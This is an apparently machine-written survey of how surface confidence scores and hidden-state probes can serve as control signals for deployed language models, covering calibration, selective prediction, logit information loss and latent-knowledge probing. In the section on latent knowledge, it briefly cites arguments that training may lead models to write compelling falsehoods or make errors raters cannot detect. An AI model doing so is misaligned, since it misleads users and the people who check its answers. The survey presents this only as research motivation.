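# Surface confidence and hidden states as control signals in deployed language models

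## Confidence scores, hidden states and probes

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every token that could come next. A service that runs the model must decide what to do with each answer. If a user asks what year a small museum opened, the service can show the model's answer, search for evidence before replying, or pass the question to a stronger and more expensive model. A wrong date misleads the user, but always searching or using the stronger model wastes money on questions the first model would have got right.

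Engineers already automate this choice. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey of systems that look up documents, describes routers that choose for each query whether to retrieve, how large a lookup budget to set and which model to run. In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), a data-analysis agent computes a confidence score for each candidate answer and abstains or escalates to a larger model when the score is too low. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses two thresholds to decide whether a model that grades other models' answers should grade an answer, retrieve evidence or abstain. On one set of factual questions, adding the option to retrieve evidence let Qwen3-8B grade 82% of answers instead of 7% at the same risk setting.

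A control signal is a score that triggers an action, such as answering, abstaining, retrieving, stopping, routing or aborting. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats control as a statistical decision in which a controller receives noisy evidence about whether a solution is on track and picks the action with the lowest expected loss. The evidence can come from the model's output or from its hidden states, the vectors it computes while producing each token. Much recent research assumes that hidden states, and how they change during a run, contain useful control information that output probabilities do not.

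In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about fictional worlds in which, for instance, smoking prevents lung cancer. The models' answers matched the stipulated facts about half the time, no better than chance. A small classifier that took the models' hidden states as input recovered the right answer about 97% of the time. All 80 test items set the evidence against common sense, so the size of this gap cannot be generalized to ordinary questions.

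### From hidden states to probabilities

Most current language models are transformers, which turn each input token into a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. A hidden state is the vector at one layer for one token position. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studies Ouro-RLTT, a small model with a stack of 48 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state.

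Each layer adds two updates to the vector it receives. The attention update brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the feed-forward update transforms the vector at its own position. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the state after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell,$$

where $a_\ell$ is the attention update and $m_\ell$ the feed-forward update. After the last layer, the model normalises the final state at the last position and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives the logits, one raw score $z_i$ for each possible next token. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

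$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

With a vocabulary of only three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The model then takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling), appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Sampling can therefore produce different answers to the same question. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

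### Surface confidence

Surface confidence is any confidence score that a system can compute from the output alone. Three such scores need only one next-token distribution. The maximum probability is the largest $p_i$, or 0.67 in the three-token example. Entropy measures how widely the distribution spreads:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

The entropy is 1.20 bits in the example and would be 1.58 bits if all three tokens were equally likely. The margin is the difference between the logits of two candidate answers. If the first two tokens in the example are YES and NO, the margin is 1. The logistic function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ converts this margin into a probability of 0.73 for YES when those two tokens are the only options.

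In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) use a logit margin to estimate whether a model's answer is correct. They give Qwen3-14B a question and its own proposed answer, then subtract the logit for "False" from the logit for "True".

For a longer answer, a system can add the logarithms of the token probabilities to get the sequence log-probability. This total penalises length, so ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give an answer with a probability of only 0.35. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) therefore averages the logarithms before converting back to a probability, which gives 0.9 in this example. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), averaging reduces the effect of length but does not remove it.

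Stated confidence is the number a model writes when a prompt asks how likely its answer is to be right. It takes little compute, but Lin and colleagues report that models tend to give high, rounded numbers. Agreement between samples can be measured without asking the model for a number. The system draws several answers and takes the share that match the most common one, so seven matches out of ten give 0.7. The compute required grows with the number of samples. Answers with the same meaning may also fail to match because they are worded differently, as with "10 cents" and "$0.10". Semantic entropy addresses this by grouping samples by meaning before measuring their spread.

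Not all of these scores measure the chance that an answer is right. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty, the spread of a model's predictions, from confidence that a particular answer is correct. A model's predictions can be spread over many phrasings of one opinion. Its samples can also agree on a wrong answer, as they did when Liang and colleagues gave a small Qwen model a maths question.

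A system can combine several scores with the wording of the prompt and the answer. Output-side information includes the prompt, the answer text, the token scores and any repeated samples. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) notes that providers of closed models often return token probabilities along with the text. Reading hidden states, by contrast, usually requires access to the model itself.

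### The path of hidden states

A hidden-state trajectory is a sequence of hidden states, and it can run along three axes: layers, tokens or the steps of an agent.

The sequence of hidden states across layers shows how the vector at one position changes as it passes through the model. In *InternalInspector I²*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2024) took the hidden state, the attention update and the feed-forward update from every layer of LLaMA-2-7B at the last input token, and trained a neural network on all of them together to predict whether the answer was correct. Ouro-RLTT produces an unusually long sequence because it runs its 48 layers four times for each token.

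A path across tokens is the sequence of hidden states at one layer, which grows as the model writes. *Trust in One Round* (2026) proposes that these paths are smooth when an answer is reliable and irregular when it is not, and measures their step-to-step variation, frequency content and overall shape. The architecture does not guarantee the proposed link between smoothness and confidence, so the measurements have to test it.

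The third axis applies to agents, systems in which a model repeatedly calls a tool, receives the result and chooses what to do next. Lin and colleagues write an agent's run as $(s_0, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_T, o_T)$, a starting state followed by alternating actions and observations. This record of text and tool results is often called a trajectory. It is different from the run's hidden-state trajectory, which consists of vectors inside the model, for example one at each action.

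### Training and testing a probe

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict a label from hidden states while the language model stays fixed. The standard choice is logistic regression, which gives the score

$$s(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

The vector $w$ holds one weight for each number in the hidden state $h$, and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the scores are high for examples with the label and low for the rest. Geometrically, the probe measures how far the hidden state lies along one direction.

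To train a classifier that predicts correctness from hidden states, Kirin sampled four answers to each of several hundred logic puzzles and labelled each one right or wrong with a truth-table checker. For each answer, Kirin averaged the hidden states over token positions at three layers on each of the four passes through the stack, then joined the averages into a vector of 24,576 numbers. With so many numbers and so few examples, a classifier can easily memorise its training data, so Kirin compressed the features and penalised large weights. No puzzle appeared in both the training and test sets.

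The choice of layer and token affects a probe's results. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes for confidence had the lowest calibration error at middle layers, typically 16 to 24, and often did worse near the output. At most layers, they also did better on states taken after the model had written its solution than on earlier states. Some researchers use the last token of the prompt, while *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) averages the last eight. That paper also reports that, for the models it examined, a widely used software library returns raw hidden states for every layer except the last, which it returns after normalisation. This difference can distort comparisons between layers.

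Testing a probe on every layer and reporting only the best test result overstates the probe's accuracy. Ding and Zhang avoided this by choosing the layer on questions that agreed with common sense, then using the same layer for questions that did not. They also trained a control probe on randomly shuffled labels. Its accuracy was 30 to 36 percentage points lower, which suggests that the real probe's accuracy did not come merely from an ability to fit any set of labels.

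Data splits and labels can also mislead. Kirin found that an earlier paper's results were inflated because examples built from the same item were in both the training and test sets. In another case, 60.6% of answers to a set of school maths problems counted as correct with a limit of 224 new tokens, while 94.2% of gradable answers were correct with a limit of 448. Many of the answers originally marked wrong had been cut off by the limit, so a probe trained on those labels would partly have learned to predict length.

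### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score, whether from the output or from a probe, can be good in two ways. It can rank right answers above wrong ones, and its numbers can match how often the answers are right.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On Kirin's logic puzzles, a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated any answer, reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. But on another 1,164 questions, token confidence combined with simple features of the question predicted correctness about as well as the probe did.

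A confidence score is calibrated if a fraction $p$ of the answers with confidence $p$ are right. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and average the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighting each bin by the number of answers it contains. The result depends partly on the number and width of the bins.

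Suppose a model gives four answers with confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, and only the first two are right. Both right answers score above both wrong ones, so AUROC is 1. But the model is severely overconfident. Its mean confidence is 0.975 and its accuracy is 0.5, so the calibration error is 0.475 with all four answers in one bin. Accepting only answers above 0.975 would still separate the right answers from the wrong ones, but finding that threshold requires answers already known to be right or wrong. A service that treated the scores as probabilities of being right and accepted everything above 0.9 would show all four answers, including the two wrong ones.

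Scores can just as easily fail in the opposite way. A confidence of 0.5 for all four answers would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* reports a similar problem. Its first, hand-weighted confidence score gave most returned answers the same value because every answer had already passed the same checks. A standard calibration method then reduced the scores to a constant.

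Recalibration is comparatively easy. Terven and colleagues fit two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, on 500 labelled examples so that $\sigma(\alpha z + \beta)$, where $z$ is the True-minus-False margin, matches the observed frequency of right answers. As long as $\alpha$ is positive, the order of the answers stays the same, so a better ranking needs a different score. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that AUROC does not change under any rescaling that preserves order, including temperature scaling, which divides logits by a constant.

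### Selective prediction and the cost of errors

Selective prediction means answering only when a score exceeds a threshold. Coverage is the fraction of questions answered, and risk is the fraction of those answers that are wrong. Lowering the threshold traces a risk-coverage curve. For the four answers above, risk is zero at 25% and 50% coverage, one third at 75% and one half at 100%.

Real confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones less reliably. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews published results on factual questions and finds AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. It also simulates a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. Cutting that model's error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%, and only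 at 0.95 or higher did it fall below 5%.

When the ranking is imperfect, the best threshold depends on the penalties for wrong answers and abstentions. Swapping the two middle outcomes in the example makes the answers with confidences of 0.99 and 0.97 right and the other two wrong, which lowers AUROC to 0.75. If the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer and 1 for an abstention, the service minimizes its total penalty by showing only the top answer, for a total of 3. If the penalties are 3 and 2, it should show the top three, for a total of 5.

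With calibrated probabilities there is a formula. Let $c_{\text{err}}$ be the cost of a wrong answer and $c_{\text{abs}}$ the cost of abstaining. An answer that is right with probability $p$ has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{\text{err}}$, so answering is better when

$$p > 1 - \frac{c_{\text{abs}}}{c_{\text{err}}}.$$

*Odds Law* (2026) states this condition under its usual name, Chow's rule. With costs of 10 and 1, the threshold is 0.9. That threshold would accept all four answers with the overconfident scores in the example, at a cost of 20 instead of 3. Scores therefore need to be calibrated if the threshold is derived from costs, but they only need to rank answers well if it is tuned on labelled examples.

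*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) presents the same trade-off as an exam. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses $L$ and an abstention scores nothing, guessing raises the expected score when the chance of being right exceeds $L/(1+L)$. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. No single penalty suits every use, since a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift.

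Terven and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on trivia questions. They compared the calibrated margin with a selector, a copy of the model fine-tuned to predict correctness from the text of the question and answer. On average across two thresholds, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, with the same calibration, the selector still beat the margin but scored worse than a system that never answered.

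The service with the museum question has more than two options, and a confidence threshold does not determine which to take. Lin and colleagues define the advantage of an intervention as the expected utility of making it minus the expected utility of carrying on. A search has a large advantage if the model never learned the opening year, but if two museums share the name, asking the user which one they mean is better. The confidence score could be equally low in both cases.

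## What it means for information to be present but not expressed

In Ding and Zhang's fictional worlds, a probe recovered correct answers that the models did not give. Those answers may have been in the hidden states but lost before the output, or they may have reached the logits, where the usual rule of picking the highest one did not select them. If the logits still contain the answer, a service can recover it with a better calculation on the output, without reading hidden states.

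### The chain from text to answer

In a language model, the input text determines the hidden states, the final hidden state determines the logits, and under greedy decoding the highest logit determines the answer. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) write $Z$ for the correct answer, $R$ for the final hidden state immediately before the output matrix, $S$ for the list of logits for the candidate answers, and $\hat{Z}$ for the candidate with the highest logit.

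The conditional entropy $H(Z \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty about $Z$ that remains for an ideal observer who sees $R$. With two equally likely answers, it is 0 bits if $R$ settles the matter and 1 bit if $R$ is no help. An observer who has $R$ can always compute $S$, and an observer who has $S$ can compute $\hat{Z}$, so the uncertainty is never smaller at a later stage than at an earlier one:

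$$H(Z \mid \hat{Z}) \ge H(Z \mid S) \ge H(Z \mid R).$$

This is the data-processing inequality: no later stage can hold more information about a label than an earlier one. The amount that the candidate logits lose is

$$I(Z;R \mid S) = H(Z \mid S) - H(Z \mid R).$$

The left-hand side, a conditional mutual information, measures how much an observer who already knows $S$ would learn about $Z$ from $R$. When it is zero, the candidate logits contain all the information about the correct answer that the final state contains.

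The same limit applies before the model starts. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) extends the chain back to context that the prompt leaves out, which no later computation can restore. If two museums share a name and nothing in the question distinguishes them, no probe can determine which one the user meant.

A probe can do better than the model's answers even when the logits have lost no information. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a two-class example. The correct answer $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the hidden state is $R = Z$, and the two logits are $S = (0, Z-2)$.

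| Correct answer $Z$ | Logits $S$ | Probability of class 1 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, −2) | 0.12 | 0 |
| 1 | (0, −1) | 0.27 | 0 |

The model always answers 0 and is wrong half the time, while a probe on the hidden state gets all of those cases right. But a decoder given the logits does just as well, because the second logit determines $Z$ exactly. Lowering the probability threshold for answering 1 from 0.5 to 0.2 would fix every error. Here $H(Z \mid \hat{Z})$ is 1 bit, and $H(Z \mid S)$ and $H(Z \mid R)$ are both 0, so all the information about $Z$ is lost when the model picks the highest logit. Such an offset could also explain some of the gap that Ding and Zhang found.

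### Where information can disappear

Picking the token with the highest logit discards the order and size of the other logits. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested six models on tracking a variable's value through Python programs. When the models answered wrong, a probe recovered the correct value 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing among the values present would, but it did not beat the model's own logits for any model. The value the probe recovered was the model's second-ranked token 29% to 41% of the time.

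A summary score such as the maximum probability or the entropy also discards information in the full set of logits. In the earlier three-token example, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, swapping the last two changes neither the maximum nor the entropy. Suppose the model is usually right when the second token is the runner-up and usually wrong when the third token is. A classifier that uses all three probabilities can then predict the errors, but a threshold on the maximum or the entropy cannot.

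Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how quickly this kind of loss shrinks as a decoder uses more logits. They showed vision-language models a scene of coloured shapes and asked for a one-word answer to whether it contained a certain object. They then trained linear probes to predict details of the scene from hidden states or from the logits for that word. For Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on the object's colour was 0.85 from the best layer and 0.14 from the top two logits, where chance is 0.12. With a few dozen logits, as many as the model has layers, accuracy was 0.84.

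Recovering details of other objects in the scene took more logits. The average error in counting those objects was 0.60 from hidden states, 1.78 from two logits and 0.84 from roughly 500 to 600 logits, compared with 2.00 for a baseline. Many commercial services return only the top 20 logits, and under that restriction accuracy on colour was at most 0.48. The labels in these tests were features of images, so the results show how much information a set of logits can contain but not whether it predicts errors.

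The full logits can keep all the information in the final state. The output matrix has one row for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary and one column for each of the $D$ numbers in the state, and $V$ is usually much larger than $D$. If no column is a linear combination of the others, the matrix has full column rank, so different states give different logits. The state can then be recovered from the logits by solving a set of linear equations.

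Softmax removes only one thing, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Ratios of probabilities avoid the problem. If $w_i$ is the row of the output matrix for token $i$, then

$$\log \frac{p_i}{p_V} = (w_i - w_V) \cdot R.$$

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) show in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* that $D$ of these ratios give the final state up to a linear map, provided the $D$ differences between rows are independent. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this takes about 4,600 log-probabilities per token instead of all 100,277. They trained a second model to reconstruct hidden prompts from such log-probabilities, collected over many generated tokens. It exactly recovered 60% of a set of coding prompts to Llama 2 Chat, compared with 17% for the best earlier method.

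Full rank is a property of the output matrix over the whole vocabulary. A list of 25 candidate logits cannot determine a state of thousands of numbers, so $I(Z;R \mid S)$ can be above zero for the candidates even when the full logits lose nothing. Rounding the logits can also lose information, because the output matrix amplifies some directions of the state far more than others. The matrix's singular values measure this amplification, and *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) studies the "dark space", the directions with the smallest 5% of these values. A change in the state along these directions barely moves any logit, so a decoder would need very precise logits to detect it. Nazir and colleagues used 100 more randomly chosen tokens than the theory requires, probably to handle a related problem, that some tokens have almost dependent rows.

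Directions with little direct effect on the logits can still affect surface confidence. The normalisation before the output matrix divides the state by its scale. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes "entropy neurons", which write mostly into directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero. They increase the scale of the state, so the division shrinks every other component. This changes the entropy of the next-token distribution but has little effect on the ranking of tokens.

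The remaining step runs from earlier layers and tokens to the final state, a single vector that must represent everything before it. In principle, this step also loses no information. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely give different final states at the last token. The proof treats the distance between the two states as a very smooth function of the model's parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that random initialisation has zero probability of hitting. The paper rules out the first case by constructing parameters that separate the prompts, and shows that gradient descent cannot move the parameters onto the set where the distance is zero.

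The proof assumes exact arithmetic and smooth activation functions. Rounding can make two prompts produce the same final state, as can giving two tokens identical input vectors. But billions of comparisons on six models found no such collisions. A prompt determines every hidden state the model computes from it, so a final state that identifies the prompt also identifies all the earlier states. If the output matrix also has full rank, the complete next-token distribution identifies the prompt.

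### Information that a limited decoder can use

These results mean that, in exact arithmetic, the text, the hidden states and the full next-token distribution all contain the same Shannon information about any label. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) similarly concluded in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the hidden states of BERT, an earlier language model, contain no more information about a word's part of speech than the original sentence does. Likewise, an observer with unlimited knowledge and computing time could work out the correct answer to a clear factual question from its wording alone, so a probe on the hidden states would give that observer no further information.

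Shannon information is the wrong measure for a control signal because it ignores how hard the information is to extract. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out that giving every sentence its own integer would preserve all the mutual information in BERT's hidden states, although the integers would be much less useful. Recovering a prompt from hidden states can also take a lot of computation. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that the right answer is unique but hard to compute. The algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues goes through the text one position at a time, trying tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces the observed state. It needs the states at every position, and they leave an efficient method that uses only the last state to future work.

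Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the ideal observer with a limited one. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of decoders that the observer may use, such as all linear classifiers, and let $f[x](z)$ be the probability that decoder $f$ gives to the true label $z$ after seeing $x$. The remaining uncertainty is the average log loss of the best decoder in the set:

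$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](z)\right].$$

The usable information is the reduction in this loss from seeing $X$ compared with seeing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible decoder, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set of decoders, computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same Shannon information as the plaintext but is almost useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it.

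A network layer can make information usable to a linear classifier without adding any information about the label. Suppose the input is two random bits, $a$ and $b$, and the label is 1 when they differ. The best logistic regression on $a$ and $b$ can do no better than guess, so the usable information is 0 bits. If a layer adds the product $ab$, the label equals $a + b - 2ab$, which a linear classifier can compute. The usable information rises to 1 bit, while the Shannon information stays at 1 bit throughout.

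Usable information can also fall as the model computes. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation may have high total information about a label but low usable information if it encodes the label in a highly nonlinear form. A linear probe can therefore do better on a middle layer than on either the text or the final layer. In Pythia-1.4B, a small model, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that probe accuracy at the end of training was 0.317 lower at the final layer than at the best layer. They caution that this does not show that information disappears.

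In principle, it makes little difference whether a linear classifier is applied to the final hidden state or to the full logits. The logits are a linear function of the state, so every linear classifier on the logits is equivalent to one on the state. If the output matrix has full rank, the reverse also holds, and a classifier on the state can outperform one on the logits only for practical reasons, such as rounding or limited training data. This equivalence does not extend to earlier layers, because the layers between them and the final state are nonlinear.

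Hewitt and colleagues measure what a hidden state adds to a baseline, the information a system already has. They train one decoder on the baseline and another on the baseline together with the hidden state, then compare their scores. The more common method trains the second decoder on the hidden state alone, which can make information seem to disappear. With the common method, the estimate of usable information about parts of speech beyond the baseline fell from 0.20 bits in one layer of ELMo, an early language model, to 0.16 in the next. With the new method, it fell from 0.22 to 0.20, so half of the apparent loss was information the word alone already revealed.

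The amount of information in the data also limits what a probe can recover. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) places each probe score between a floor, the score that simple inputs allow, and a ceiling, the score that the full input allows. In small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies, the share of variance that a probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on a new kind of data. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe recovered about four-fifths of the range between floor and ceiling in both cases, so the lower score was not evidence of a worse representation.

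### Testing for information that the logits lack

Ravulapalli and Chadha based an experiment on the formula for lost information. If the candidate logits contain all the information in the final state, the best possible decoders of each should have equal log loss. They gave Pythia-1.4B prompts that listed six entities with a task for each, followed by distracting text and a question about one entity's task. They trained one linear decoder on the final state and another on the logits of 25 candidate tasks, using different prompt wording for training and testing.

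On the 193 test questions that the fully trained model got wrong, the test detected no advantage for the hidden state. The logit decoder's log loss minus the state decoder's was −0.007 (95% interval −0.179 to 0.162), where a positive difference favours the state. Over all 250 test questions, the difference was 0.096 (95% interval −0.051 to 0.238). After only 1,000 training steps, the difference on errors was −1.811, a clear advantage for the logits. By the data-processing inequality, an ideal state decoder would do at least as well as an ideal logit decoder. Overfitting could explain the logits' advantage, since the state contains far more numbers than the 25 logits and each decoder had only 20 training examples per task.

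This is weak evidence that the final state and the logits are equally informative, because both decoders performed near chance on the fully trained model's errors. The state decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the logit decoder 18.1%, while choosing at random among the six tasks in the prompt would give 16.7%. In a separate implementation, a probe at a layer chosen on other data recovered the right task on 95.3% of the model's errors. The right task was therefore easy to decode somewhere in the network, but comparing the final state with the logits cannot show where it became harder to use.

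Ravulapalli and Chadha also used a probe to repair the model's answers. When the probe and the model disagreed, they added a vector to the hidden state that pointed from the model's answer towards the probe's and was half as long as the state, then ran the remaining layers. This lowered accuracy over 400 questions from 0.255 to 0.238 at training step 8,000, but raised it from 0.323 to 0.753 at step 143,000, the end of training. In Pythia-6.9B, accuracy likewise fell from 0.201 to 0.190 at step 8,000 and rose from 0.321 to 0.597 at the end. In the smaller model, the repair fixed 66.8% of errors at the end of training, while a wrong vector of the same length fixed 7.7%.

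Hidden states may still have influenced the answer despite the early failure. At step 8,000, pointing the vector towards the true answer repaired 239 of 298 errors in Pythia-1.4B, while pointing it towards the probe's answer repaired 56. The two vectors are identical whenever the probe is right, so the probe must have been wrong on at least 183 of those errors. By the end of training, the two vectors repaired 241 and 174 of 271 errors, respectively. Because the researchers chose different layers at different checkpoints, these totals do not show how much of the change came from a better probe and how much from a change in the model's response to the vector. A successful repair also does not show that the unmodified model uses the same direction.

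He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found a much clearer gap near the start of training. They gave Pythia-6.9B sentence openings such as "The keys to the cabinet" and compared the logits for "are" and "is". At step 512, a linear probe on the final state identified whether the subject was singular or plural with 93% accuracy, while the model preferred the correct verb on 50% of the items, the chance rate. Probes on the prompt's tokens alone stayed near chance. By step 2,000, both the probe and the model were right on every item.

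This is compatible with the result on Pythia-1.4B because the two papers test different things. He et al. count information as expressed when the margin between the two verbs has the correct sign. Ravulapalli and Chadha train a decoder on a longer list of logits, and the decoder can find patterns that no single margin shows. A model that always prefers "is" would also get 50% accuracy on balanced items, and in that case a different threshold might still separate singular from plural.

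He and colleagues attribute part of the early lag to the output matrix, which is still being trained. They trained a set of 31-million-parameter models that differed only in that matrix's learning rate. The gap between a probe and the model's output closed by step 2,048 with the slowest rate and by step 1,024 in the other runs. The final losses were within 0.06 of each other, so a faster rate mainly affected how early the model expressed the information.

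Some gaps between probe and model accuracy remained at the end of normal training. On sentence openings such as "The author that admires the senators", a probe on Pythia-1B was right every time, but the model preferred the correct verb on only 79% of items. The same kind of probe was only 56% accurate before training, so the model had learned most of what the probe decoded. Comparisons of numbers gave larger gaps but weaker evidence. When asked which of two numbers was greater, Pythia-6.9B was right 63% of the time, compared with 100% for the probe. But a probe on the untrained model reached 86%, probably by learning the value of each number from its token.

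## The view that hidden states hold more than the output shows

Many researchers expect gaps between what probes detect and what models answer to remain after training. They think training shapes the text a model writes, while the computation behind it can keep evidence that the final answer and the usual confidence scores leave out. They claim that a simple probe can extract this evidence at some layer. This view is compatible with the result that a prompt determines every hidden state.

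*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) gives the main argument for this view. Truth is a useful feature for many tasks, so training can lead a model to represent it internally. But the usual training objectives reward something other than truth. A model that learns to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions. A chatbot that learns to maximise engagement may write compelling falsehoods, and one that learns from human ratings may make errors that the raters cannot detect. Burns and colleagues think larger models alone are unlikely to solve this, because the problem lies in the objective, not the model's abilities.

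Later papers offer more specific hypotheses about post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, suggest that post-training may concentrate probability on a single answer, leaving other correct answers with almost none, or may favour fluent answers over factual ones. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, suggest that training a model not to make things up may make it less likely to make educated guesses.

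### History: early probes for truth and uncertainty

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier that uses a model's hidden states as it reads or writes a statement to estimate the probability that the statement is true. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), the classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, and they trained separate versions on five layers of OPT-6.7B and Llama 2-7B. They trained each version on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it could not rely on facts about the training topics. However, the method needs statements already labeled true or false, and a classifier can learn any feature that separates the two groups.

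Burns and colleagues had already proposed a method that needs no labels, contrast-consistent search. It relies on the fact that "Yes" and "No" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question. For each question, the method creates one statement that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and takes the model's hidden state for each. It then subtracts the average state of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" state, and does the same for "No", to remove the difference that comes only from the answer word. A linear probe turns the two results into $p^+$ and $p^-$, the probabilities that the "Yes" and "No" statements are true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

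$$\left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The final probability for "Yes" is the average of $p^+$ and $1-p^-$, which is 0.85 for the first pair.

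Across five models and ten datasets, this method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 62.8% for choosing the answer the model rated more probable. Burns and colleagues also tried a stronger output-based baseline, which shifted the decision threshold until the model gave each answer equally often. That raised accuracy to 67.2%, so about half of the original gap came from a simple offset in the logits. The remaining four points may slightly overstate the probe's advantage, because the loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", and the researchers used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy on each test set.

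Another test of the method used misleading prompts that began with several wrongly answered questions. Most models were robust to these prompts, but UnifiedQA's threshold-adjusted accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This supports the view more directly than the averages do, because the prompt changed the model's answers without making the right ones harder to decode.

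The main objection is that the two losses are not specific to truth, since any property that holds for exactly one statement in each pair can satisfy them. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the statements, which is the answer word. The method then implicitly relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge, which it may not be.

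Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoided labels differently, by training probes to predict semantic entropy, the spread of a model's sampled answers after grouping them by meaning. For each training question, they sampled ten answers, computed the semantic entropy and classified it as high or low. They then trained a logistic regression to predict that class from one hidden state, either at the end of the prompt or near the end of a single answer. The probe at the end of the prompt can estimate semantic entropy before the model writes an answer.

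The probes predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. In one check, Kossen and colleagues accompanied each trivia question with a passage containing the answer. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's entropy estimates also fell, although its training had included no such passages. Some of the highest scores came from a biomedical dataset with many yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers, so a probe could do well there just by recognising the type of question.

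These probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. On new datasets, their AUROC was 2 to 11 points higher than that of the correctness probes. They did not match the methods that draw ten extra samples, including semantic entropy itself. Semantic entropy, which the probes are trained to predict, is a surface confidence score that any service able to draw the samples could compute from the output. These results show that hidden states can provide a control signal with less computation, but not that they contain evidence of error that the samples lack.

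### Finding errors at the answer tokens

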